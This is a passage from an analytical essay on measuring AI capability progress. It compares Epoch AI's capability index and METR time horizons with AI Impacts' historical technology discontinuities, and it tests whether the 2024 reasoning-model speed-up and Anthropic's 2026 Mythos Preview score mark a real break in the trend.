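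The way we observe progress can therefore hide a real jump as well as make steady progress look like one. Greenblatt warns against assuming that progress will be as smooth when far more money is at stake. A company that could beat its rivals by a wide margin might have good reason to do so.

### Where a real jump could come from

Many small, independent improvements can reach a model at the same time. If a company trains one very large model a year, a hundred separate advances may go into the same training run. Capability still rises continuously as the model trains, but the gains from a year of research may appear within weeks. More frequent releases would not smooth out this jump, because no better model existed earlier.

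A sudden increase in spending could have the same effect. GPT-3 had 175 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a model, about ten times as many as the largest language model a few months earlier. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere suggested that GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity. A commenter objected that OpenAI had followed a known relationship between a model's size and its accuracy at predicting text, so any jump was in spending rather than technology. Another replied that several historical jumps also came from spending, and that GPT-3 could have been on trend at predicting text but above trend at reasoning or writing code.

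A jump makes progress less smooth even if it comes from a company spending more. But there is a limit to how far ahead of the trend spending can put a project. The same discussion estimated that a secret project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $1 trillion, or 10,000 times as much as the AI projects of the time. Even that would have put its computing power slightly less than four years ahead of the trend. Companies now spend far more than those projects did, which leaves less room for such a leap.

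A new method could also cause a jump in the underlying trend. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research group AI Impacts considers the idea that general intelligence depends on one simple algorithm, whose discovery could bring most of the gain at once. The group answers that people have invented many simple things before, and large jumps have still been rare.

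New methods also often start out worse than the ones they replace. For example, the type of transistor that later made miniaturisation possible was inferior in its first years. By the time a new method takes the record, it may be only slightly ahead, and its main effect is faster progress afterwards. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) found this pattern, a slope change without a large level shift, in land speed records. Around the arrival of jet-powered cars, the average yearly gain rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour, yet no record was more than ten years ahead of the overall linear trend.

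A third possibility is that a capability stays out of reach until its last missing component works. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles per hour in 1903, roughly the speed that the fastest ocean liners averaged in 1909. If it had had enough range to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But no plane crossed nonstop until 1919, when planes were about four times as fast as the liners. The speed of crossing the Atlantic therefore jumped, even though neither the speed nor the range of planes had.

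The same could happen in AI if an agent can do everything a job requires except one thing. Lizka Vaintrob gives a smaller example in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*. If a model's score on a 300-problem mathematics benchmark rises by 20 percentage points, the model may have become better at mathematics in general, or it may have learned one skill that lets it solve 60 similar problems.

AI Impacts has a good reply to arguments from thresholds. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres per second, manufacturers would spend up to a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might then jump without a jump in usefulness per dollar. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern. The energy released per kilogram of explosive rose at once by an amount that would have taken about 7,000 years at the earlier rate of progress, but the cost of a given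 explosive effect did not clearly fall.

The reply works only if developers know where the threshold is and can make progress toward it by spending more. If they learn which component was missing only after the jump, their earlier spending won't have smoothed it.

### What the index assumes

Whether AI progress has been smooth so far depends on how researchers measure it. Ho and colleagues assumed that a benchmark score rises in proportion to capability, except where the test is far too hard or far too easy. Rounding off the corners of that line gives the logistic curve behind the ECI. They fitted the curve by minimising the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values.

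Ho and colleagues fitted this model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. That is about a fifth of the 6,802 scores that testing every model on every benchmark would have produced. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version of the same formula, which produces a range of plausible values for each score.

The formula does not fix the zero or the unit of the scale. Its predictions depend only on the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by a slope, so they stay the same if we add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. On the scale that Ho and colleagues first used, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81. The public index fixes the same two models at 150 and 130. GPT-5's score is therefore 46% higher on one scale and 15% higher on the other, but neither percentage is meaningful, because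 the zero is arbitrary. The relative sizes of gaps are the same on both scales. For example, the gap between o3 and GPT-5 is roughly a sixth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, with o3 below GPT-5.

Reducing each system to a single number works fairly well. The predictions explained an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 recorded scores, and 81% on those with more than 40.

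The precision of capability estimates depends on having benchmarks of the right difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of the statistical model. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would place an AI model at 161.6 points, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% would place it at 176, give or take 4. Gains at the frontier are therefore hardest to measure when AI models have nearly solved the existing tests and researchers have not yet built harder ones.

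### Whether equal steps are really equal

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the ECI is linear, so in theory a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This is an assumption of the logistic curve, which counts a rise from 27% to 50% as equal to one from 50% to 73%, and the scores cannot confirm it.

IQ tests have the same problem. Test designers set the scale by fitting results to a bell curve, and nobody has shown that the 15 points from 85 to 100 represent the same difference in intelligence as the 15 points from 130 to 145.

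Another S-shaped curve might fit the benchmark scores about as well but space the models differently. This matters little for large gaps, since GPT-5 would still be far above GPT-4, but small gaps, such as the one between o3 and o3-pro, could change noticeably.

A more serious problem is that the statistical model uses the same curve for every benchmark, apart from its position and slope. There is no obvious reason for scores on chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks to rise with general ability in the same way. If each benchmark could have its own shape, the scores could be used only to rank the AI models, and a straight line on the chart could become almost any rising curve.

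Researchers also design benchmarks with current models in mind. Vaintrob notes that when existing tests cannot separate two similar models, researchers have more reason to build one that can. If progress slowed but each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, scores would still climb quickly on each one. The ECI's formula can detect this because it gives narrower benchmarks steeper slopes, but only if the benchmarks' curves share a shape and enough models have taken both old and new tests.

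The mix of subjects can shift too. If most of the new, difficult benchmarks test mathematics and programming, models that are good at those subjects will rise on the index. Adding more benchmarks may not help, because they tend to share the same biases. Vaintrob suggests that 20 benchmarks showing the same trend might be worth only three independent pieces of evidence.

Researchers could check some of this by refitting the index with different curves, scoring each model using only benchmarks that existed before it did, or letting the slopes differ between benchmarks made before and after a model. Ho and colleagues made a start by relaxing the shape of the curve in an appendix. If the trend still appeared after all these checks, it would be more believable, but it would still describe success at answering benchmark questions, which may not rise in proportion to whatever people mean by capability.

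A shift in the mix isn't necessarily an error, either. If reasoning matters more for strong models than for weak ones, a good index should give it more weight toward the top of its scale.

Choosing a scale takes judgement even when the units have an everyday meaning. Vaintrob is more comfortable with METR's time horizon because hours are a natural quantity. But METR's estimate rose from about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If hours measured capability directly, that single update would have added more than all earlier AI progress combined. Most people would reject that conclusion and use the logarithm of the time horizon instead, as Epoch AI does.

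### What survives a change of scale

Whether AI has improved at a constant rate for years depends on the scale, because stretching the vertical axis unevenly can turn a straight line into a curve. But a true gap would appear on every scale that keeps the models in the same order. If capability went from 140 to 150 with no working systems in between, changing the scale could make the gap look larger or smaller but could not remove it.

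The sampling explanation requires progress to be roughly steady only from one release to the next, not constant over the whole period, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. If a time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 1.35 over 53 days, the average gap between recent records. Halfway through that gap, it has grown by a factor of 1.16, close to the 1.18 a straight line would give. Over a year, it grows eightfold, and the midpoint is 2.8, where a straight line would give 4.5. The choice of scale therefore barely affects the step formula for releases a month or two apart, but it matters a lot when comparing 2023 with 2026.

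### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measured jumps in other technologies by how early they arrived. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* amounts to this formula:

jump in years = (new record − old record) / past yearly rate − years since the old record

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 is 100 years of progress at the old rate, made in five years, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large.

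Superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough, are a real example. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* uses a rate of 0.41 degrees a year for the period up to 1986, when the record stood at 35 kelvin. In 1987 a new ceramic superconducted at 93 kelvin. That 58-degree increase would have taken about 141 years at the old rate but took one, which put the record about 140 years ahead of the earlier trend.

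Measuring each jump in years of progress and subtracting the wait since the previous record removes the sampling artifact. If a record stood for a century and then rose by exactly a century's worth of progress, the adjusted jump would be zero. The earlier table of record-setting releases uses the same subtraction in ECI points, and dividing the remaining differences by the yearly rate would convert them to years.

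Old records are often sparse, so AI Impacts counted a jump only if at least two earlier records existed and it did not suspect that others were missing. When a date or value was uncertain, it used the latest possible date and the lowest possible value. For example, it dated progress made sometime between 2010 and 2015 to 2015, and recorded a value between 10 and 12 as 10. Both choices shrink the jump at that record, though they can enlarge the next one.

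The choice of past trend matters even more. AI Impacts treated each trend as linear or exponential unless it was clearly something else, and leaned toward exponential in doubtful cases. It calculated the rate from the first and last points of its chosen period. It did not assume a new, faster trend after one surprising record, but usually did after two in a row.

How far ahead of trend a jump looks depends on whether we assume linear or exponential growth. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives the example of suspension bridges, whose record span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929. The George Washington Bridge added more than 500 metres in 1931. At the earlier average of 3.8 metres a year, that increase came about 130 years early. If we instead assume constant percentage growth from the same records, it came only about 54 years early.

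The choice of trend matters even more for ships. Measured against linear or exponential trends, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships made eleven moderate jumps between 1637 and 1876. A curve that grows faster than exponentially fits the same records with no jumps. The Great Eastern, an enormous civilian steamship, was about 400 years ahead of the linear or exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the steeper curve.

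For this reason, AI Impacts added a second test. A researcher judged subjectively whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend, and called it "robust" if it did. If earlier records were scattered or had no consistent shape, a new one could be far from the best guess without being very surprising.

### Ten jumps of more than a century

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust.

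| Year | Event | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| c. 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | SS Great Eastern | Size of ships | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
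| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | New ceramic superconductor | Working temperature | 140 |

AI Impacts found large, robust jumps in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. When it also counted smaller and less certain jumps, it found 63 in 20 trends. On average, the large, robust jumps accounted for only 14% of the total progress in a trend.

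Some of the jumps come from the choice of what to measure. The first telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so it was a huge advance for a short message but slower than a ship for a very long one. The Paris Gun's shells reached a great height because the German army wanted to frighten Paris from a distance and gave up accuracy and a useful payload to do it. By contrast, total transatlantic communications capacity never jumped by even ten years' worth of progress.

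Jumps often came with changes in the rate of progress. Of the 38 trends, 15 had a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the superconductor record of 1987, for example, the rate rose from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year. This pattern suggests that after a real jump, forecasters should be less confident that the old rate will return, though AI Impacts had not tested the pattern carefully.

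### How the cases were chosen

The 32% figure comes from a search for abrupt progress, so it doesn't mean that a third of all technologies have a large jump. AI Impacts collected about 90 suggestions, partly by offering a reward, and searched online images for graphs with sudden rises. It therefore describes its results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. However, it could also have missed some jumps, because it studied some trends for only part of their history.

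Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called the discontinuity "big" in 12 of the 50 (24%). If a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, the share falls to 8%.

Although this sample is less biased, the method is less exact, because Sempere judged most cases after reading an encyclopedia article. He acknowledges that his interest in discontinuities may have led him to find too many. Broad categories such as robotics also contain many technologies, so a jump in just one can count for the whole category. Of the eight areas that both studies cover, AI Impacts found a jump in three, while Sempere listed seven as plausible big discontinuities.

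### What the base rate means for AI

Technologies have sometimes improved in large jumps, so the fact that they usually improve gradually doesn't rule out a jump in AI. But large jumps are uncommon at any particular moment. Even in AI Impacts' sample, only 1.4% of new data points were large robust jumps, so a surprising model is not, by itself, good evidence of one.

In its earlier article, AI Impacts wrote that it had found no convincing argument for putting the chance of a large discontinuity in AI above the "extremely low base rate" for all technologies. It had then verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. Its later count weakens the case for a low base rate, but not its replies to the individual arguments. Sempere raised his estimate of the chance of a large robust discontinuity in AI to about 30%, but said he had not done so in a principled way.

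There is little direct evidence from AI. AI Impacts found no jump in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018 that equaled more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The most visible jump, in 2007, equaled a little over five years. It also found no such jump in image recognition when AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning famous, won the ImageNet contest in 2012, but it had only two years of earlier results for comparison. Neither case is much evidence about systems that can do many kinds of work.

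One commenter on Sempere's post rejected the whole exercise, pointing out that coronavirus cases also follow a smooth curve, yet the pandemic did not feel gradual to decision-makers. This is a fair objection to using smooth graphs to predict how prepared people will be, but it doesn't affect the narrower question of whether a model is ahead of its trend.

A bigger obstacle is that AI Impacts' thresholds are far too high for recent AI. Even a moderate discontinuity requires a jump equal to ten years of progress, which would be 140 points on the ECI at 14 points a year. The whole rise from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5 was about 50 points. A model could arrive three years early and disrupt every company's plans without meeting that threshold.

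The same formula works with months in place of decades. o1 gained 6.0 points in 96 days. At the pace of 6 points a year before reasoning models, that gain should have taken about a year, so o1 arrived roughly nine months early. Allowing for errors in the two scores, it could have been anywhere from about four to sixteen months early. At the later pace of 14 points a year, the central estimate falls to two months.

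## How to test for a real break: the 2024 speed-up

A model can arrive months ahead of its trend, as o1 did, without any change in the trend itself. When a new model gains more than usual, there are four possible explanations:

- A sampling artifact: progress was steady, but the release gap was long.
- An *outlier*: this model is above the trend, and later models will rejoin it.
- A *level shift*: the trend line has risen once, and progress continues from there at the old rate.
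- A *slope change*: the rate of progress has changed for good.

A level shift or a slope change is a *trend break*, a change in the underlying trend itself.

Suppose capability has been rising by one point a month, and a new model usually comes out every four months and scores four points higher than the last. Then a model comes out that scores eight points higher. The table shows what each explanation predicts for that model and the next three.

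| Explanation | Gains of the four models | Distance above the old trend line |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling artifact (the wait was eight months) | 8, 4, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Outlier | 8, 0, 4, 4 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| Level shift | 8, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Slope change (the pace doubles) | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 4, 8, 12, 16 |

A sampling artifact and a level shift produce the same gains, so you need dates as well as scores to tell them apart. After an outlier, the next model only matches the record, so people may conclude that progress has stalled. A level shift and a slope change look identical until the next model is released.

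### Whether a high score carries over

How much a high score should raise expectations depends on how progress works. In one simple account, the trend depends only on time, and each model lands somewhere around it:

score = a + bt + e

where e is that model's own deviation from the line. A model four points above the line then says almost nothing about the next one, which should land near the line as usual. In another account, progress builds on the last level reached:

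new level = last level + latest advance

Here the next model starts from the higher level, so it should also be about four points ahead of the old line.

We can run a rough test on the leftovers in the earlier table of record-setting releases, where each leftover is the observed step minus the expected one. If models scatter around a fixed line, neighbouring leftovers should have a correlation of −0.5. If advances accumulate and the scores are exact, the correlation should be about zero. For the twelve steps from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, it is −0.57.

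This is only weak evidence for the fixed line, because there are just twelve steps and errors in the scores would push the correlation below zero even if every real advance carried over. In either case, part of an unusually high score will probably disappear by the next release.

### Testing the first reasoning models

The quickest way to test a large gain is to divide it by the time between releases. When OpenAI released o1-mini on 12 September 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 84 days earlier, held the record. o1-mini scored 6.6 points higher, and o1 added another 6.0 points 96 days later. That is 12.7 points in 180 days, or about 26 a year. The gain would have been 3 points at the 6 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for non-reasoning models, so the time between releases explains only a small part of it.

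The next check is for measurement error. It is very unlikely to explain the rest, because Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and o1's 90% range begins at 140.9.

Later models show whether the gain lasted. Epoch's line for reasoning models begins 4.7 points above its line for non-reasoning models, which is about nine months of progress at the old pace. By February 2025, the gap was 8.3 points. If the older line had continued to June 2026, the gap would have reached about 18 points. This pattern looks like a level shift combined with a slope change, because the gap would have returned to zero after an outlier and stayed at 4.7 points after a level shift alone.

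GPT-6 Astra was a fairer test, because Epoch had fitted its line to records that ended with Claude Fable 5. The line predicted 165.3 for early September 2026, and Lee listed Astra at 166. In mid-August, the public frontier was still two points below the line, so anyone judging then could have mistaken an ordinary gap for a slowdown.

A break in the whole field should also appear at more than one company. DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released by the end of March 2025, scored between 139.7 and 144.6, while the older line was at about 135 or 136. But Google's earlier reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, scored only 136.2, so the new method did not guarantee a large lead.

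Dating models by when they were completed rather than released could move the break. If OpenAI waited longer than companies usually do to release its first reasoning models, capability jumped earlier than the release dates suggest.

Finally, a real break should have a cause, such as a new method or a sudden increase in spending. Developers trained reasoning models with much more *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, and let them work through problems at length before replying. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 come close to a controlled comparison. Both were built on the same pretrained model, and estimates collected by Epoch AI imply that R1 took only about 18% more computing power in total. R1 came out 25 days after V3 and scored 6.6 points higher, about a year of progress at the old pace.

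### Lucky records and frequent releases

Researchers usually keep only record-setting releases because they want to know what the best models can do, but this favours lucky scores. Suppose several companies have equally good models, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is roughly what Epoch's ranges imply for recent models. The highest score will be too high by an average of 0.8 points with two models, 1.7 with five and 2.3 with ten. The record therefore rises as more companies compete, even if no model is better. A very lucky score can also stop a later, better model from setting a record, so that model disappears from the data.

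A lucky score early in the series can also make later progress look faster. The slow line in Epoch's September analysis starts with the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 126.2 points. The version from three months later scored 121.9. If we start with the later version and add the GPT-4 Turbo score that would then count as a record, the slow line's slope rises from 6.4 points a year to about 9.5. Removing that one uncertain early score reduces the apparent speed-up from 2.2 times to 1.5 times.

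More frequent releases also raise the public frontier for a while, though too little to explain the speed-up. The shift from GPT-4's long lead to records lasting 53 days on average added less than two points by the shortfall formula, out of a 36-point rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. But a busy period contributes more data points, so it has more influence on a fitted line.

### Epoch AI's April 2026 study

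To deal with these problems, Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four metrics and prepared the data for each in four ways. The metrics were:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- an index of mathematical ability, built from several benchmarks with the same kind of logistic curve as the ECI;
- a similar index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

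| Data version | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Records | Every model that beat all earlier releases |
| Named releases | The main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| Daily maximum | The best score so far on each day, flat between records |
| Daily interpolation | A value for each day, on straight lines joining the records |

Daily interpolation corrects for the faster release schedule, but it still connects the same records, which are inflated by luck. The named releases are a better check on luck because they include models that did not set a record.

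Epoch then fitted eight curves to each version. In the formulas below, y is the score, t is the number of years since the first observation, and the other letters are values the computer estimates.

| Curve | Form |
|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt |
| Reasoning split | Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a break that the computer selects |
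| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at t₀ |

A curve with more adjustable values will usually fit past data better, even if it predicts badly. Epoch therefore scored the curves by *expanding-window cross-validation*, which imitates forecasting. For the ECI, Epoch first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions were from later scores. It then added one more observation, refitted the curves and repeated the test. For the other metrics, the first cutoff dates ranged from January 2024 to January 2025.

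Epoch chose average error over the following six months as its main measure before comparing the curves. It also checked whether dropping a single model, or a tenth of the daily values, would change which curve won. A curve counted among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials.

The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the main conclusions held for all four versions of the data. Separating reasoning models from other models gave the best predictions across the three metrics. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and also improved about two to three times as fast as the others.

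Several other accelerating curves also did well on individual metrics, so the study could not establish a precise growth rate. The choice of curve affects forecasts, because the reasoning split implies a steady pace from now on, while an exponential or a hyperbola implies that progress will keep speeding up.

The reasoning split also relies on hindsight. Epoch's researchers knew in 2026 that reasoning models had become important, but a forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to draw a separate line for models that nobody had released.

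WeirdML showed no acceleration: a single straight line fitted its results best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted work. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could also have missed a real break.

### Why the date and size of the break move

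Before the April study, Epoch AI had estimated the ECI break from 17 records between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two lines that had to meet, tried 5,000 dates for the meeting point and kept the one with the smallest errors. Ho and colleagues had also fitted two lines to their version of the scores. In each estimate, progress sped up, but the date and size of the speed-up differ.

| Analysis | Metric and data | Break | Change in pace |
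|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Capability scores from 2023 | April 2024 | 1.95 times |
| Ho and colleagues | The same, with earlier models | Mid-2024 | 1.7 times |
| Epoch AI | ECI, December 2021 to December 2025 | 8 April 2024 | From 8.3 to 15.5 points a year |
| Epoch AI | METR's time horizon | October 2024 | 1.4 times |
| Epoch AI | ECI, March 2023 to June 2026 | September 2024, set by the first reasoning models | From 6 to 14 points a year, plus a jump |

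In the estimate with 17 records, two lines fitted better than one even after a penalty for the extra parameters. When Epoch repeatedly resampled the records, this result held 80% to 90% of the time, depending on the penalty. The size and date of the speed-up were much less certain. The 90% range for the size was 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the range for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, ending before o1-mini's release.

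The early date comes partly from requiring the lines to meet. A continuous fit can't include a sudden jump, so it can only approximate one by turning upward sooner. Epoch's two separate lines from September 2026 are 4.7 points apart when reasoning models arrive in September 2024, and their slopes differ by 7.8 points a year. The reasoning line, extended backwards, therefore meets the other line about seven months earlier, in February 2024. This is how a continuous fit can put the break in spring 2024 even if the real cause arrived that September.

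The two estimates of the old pace, 8 and 6 points a year, differ mainly because their data start at different times. The 17 records include the rapid rise to GPT-4 in 2022 and early 2023. The September analysis starts with GPT-4, just before a year in which the record barely moved.

Searching the data for the best break point can also create the appearance of a break. From o1-mini to GPT-5, the ECI record rose by 14.8 points a year, and from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 by 14.9. If we instead divide the same period at GPT-5 Pro, released two months after GPT-5, the pace seems to rise from 12.8 to 18.2. This is because GPT-5 Pro happened to score two points below the trend line, which lowers the first rate and raises the second.

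A formal test has to allow for this search. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI models with human experts at choosing research experiments, uses a *Chow scan*. This method tries a break at every model's release date that leaves at least three models on each side, and measures how much better two lines fit the data than one. The largest improvement marks the most likely break. But the largest of many improvements will often be big by chance, so it must be compared with the largest improvement the same search would find in data without a break.

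For a measure of how efficiently models used computing power in their experiments, *TasteVal* found a break on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. For a related measure, based on performance, adding a break also improved the fit most on that date. But the same search would find an equally large improvement about 12% of the time in data with no break, so the researchers kept a single line. The case for a general break would have been much stronger if both measures had passed the test.

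### How soon a break becomes visible

Ho and colleagues used simulations to test how quickly their method would detect an acceleration. They created artificial AI models whose capability rose steadily and then sped up on a chosen date. A typical setup had 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks of steadily rising difficulty, with each model tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The method estimated each model's capability from the scores alone, fitted two lines to the frontier and reported an acceleration if the ratio of their slopes passed a threshold.

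With moderate noise, and with every model speeding up, the method detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the usual level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter did. A fourfold acceleration was barely easier to detect than a twofold one.

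The method also raised many false alarms. When there was no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. If one period in five contained a real acceleration and the method caught every one, about 60% of its alarms would still be false. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag periods for closer study, not as proof. A threshold of exactly two would have missed the 2024 speed-up, which they estimated at 1.95.

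A stricter test would take longer than two or three months. Epoch AI publishes a 90% range for where the next record should fall if the current trend continues. On the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the top of this range was about 5 points above the trend line. If the pace had doubled that day, new records would have pulled away from the line by about 1.2 points a month. Because the range also widens with time, it would have taken more than five months for a typical record to land above it. A sudden jump of six points would have shown up with the first model.

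### Rival explanations of the 2024 change

Epoch attributes the acceleration to reasoning models but cautions that the label covers several changes made within a few months. Companies used more reinforcement learning, gave models more computing power while they worked on an answer, and trained them to write out their reasoning. The DeepSeek comparison suggests that these changes together produced a real jump, but it doesn't show which one mattered most or why later progress was also faster.

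Reasoning models also don't explain the whole speed-up, because progress in non-reasoning models sped up too. Their best score barely moved in the year after GPT-4, then rose by 11.1 points over the next year, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5. Epoch's single line for these models is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, as you would expect if progress were accelerating. Companies may already have been using better data or more reinforcement learning before they released models that reasoned at length.

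Progress may instead have been unusually slow in 2023 and then returned to its earlier pace. In Epoch's older dataset, the record rose from 109.0 in December 2021 to 125.8 with GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 13 points a year, which is close to the recent pace. But the 90% range for the 2021 score is 27 points wide, so the data are too uncertain to tell whether progress in 2024 reached a new pace or returned to an earlier one.

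The measurements may also have changed. Many newer benchmarks test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, so the index may have started to favor the strengths of reasoning models just as those models arrived. METR's tasks could have a similar effect, because models first mastered very short tasks and then moved on to longer ones, where success rates rise more steeply. If both metrics became more sensitive at about the same time, their agreement is weaker evidence of a real speed-up than it seems.

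A revision by METR (2026) shows how much the choice of tasks can affect the results. METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured 14 models. The estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. For those released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

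Companies might also have trained their models to do well on the benchmarks they report. Ho and colleagues tested this by estimating each model's capability twice, once from benchmarks that major developers had reported and once from the others. The estimates from reported benchmarks were higher by the equivalent of about three ECI points, but splitting the benchmarks at random often produced differences nearly as large. Because the test used only benchmarks from 2024 onward, it can't show whether this kind of training increased in 2024.

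A less deliberate form of specialisation is harder to rule out. The three metrics that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, accept the recent gains but dispute that they will continue at the same rate. They treat a model's time horizon as the product of its basic ability and its reasoning ability, each of which follows an S-shaped curve. When basic ability began to level off, reasoning ability was just starting to improve, so the product kept growing. In their fit, growth in basic ability peaked in November 2024, and growth in reasoning ability would peak in June 2026. Without another breakthrough of similar size, progress would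 then level off.

They also fitted a single S-curve to METR's data and found that it had passed its steepest point in June 2025. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they measured errors in the time horizon itself, which gives most of the weight to the latest and longest horizons. METR fits the logarithm, so a doubling from one minute to two counts as much as a doubling from one hour to two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and say their aim was to show how fragile the exponential forecast is.

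Later models have ruled out the single S-curve. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. This one is steepest in mid-2025, when measured time horizons were between one and a half and two hours, so it implies a ceiling of three or four hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is about 12 hours. METR had rejected S-curves because, while growth shows no sign of slowing, small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

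The version with two S-curves is harder to test because it predicts about the same growth as METR's exponential until July 2026. By then, the strongest models had reached METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurement, so METR would need longer tasks to tell whether growth in the time horizon had started to slow.

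## One jump or a faster trend: Anthropic's models in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners. On the AECI, the company's own capability index, the model scored far above the trend of earlier Claude models. Over the next seven months, some people read that score as an outlier, some as a one-time jump from a larger kind of model, and some as the start of faster progress.

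### A slope that rests on one model

Anthropic built the AECI by adapting Epoch AI's code and adding its own benchmarks. The index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models have scores on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so the link between the two sets is weak, which is why AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

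To look for an acceleration, Anthropic split its models at a chosen date, estimated a slope for each side and divided the later slope by the earlier one. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post about the results, gives the slopes for two possible split dates. The last two columns below show each later slope multiplied by the time it covers.

| Break placed at | Old slope (points a year) | New slope | Ratio | Days until Mythos Preview | Rise over those days |
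|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 134 | 10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | 61 | 11.3 |

Both new lines rise about 11 points, but one does so in less than half the time, so almost all of the difference between 1.86 and 4.28 comes from the choice of date.

Drawing a line between two models' scores gives a third answer. The post gives scores of about 153 for Opus 4.6 and about 161 for Mythos Preview, both read off Anthropic's chart. The line between them rises by 48 points a year, about three times the old rate. At the old rate, the eight-point gain would have taken roughly six months. Two months of progress at 4.28 times the old rate would equal the "over eight months" in the post's title.

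Any error in the newest score also has a large effect over such a short period:

error in slope = error in score / time covered

If Mythos Preview's score is two points too high, that error raises the slope since Opus 4.6 by 12 points a year, more than three quarters of the old rate. It raises the slope since Opus 4.5 by about 5 points a year, and would raise a slope measured over a full year by only 2.

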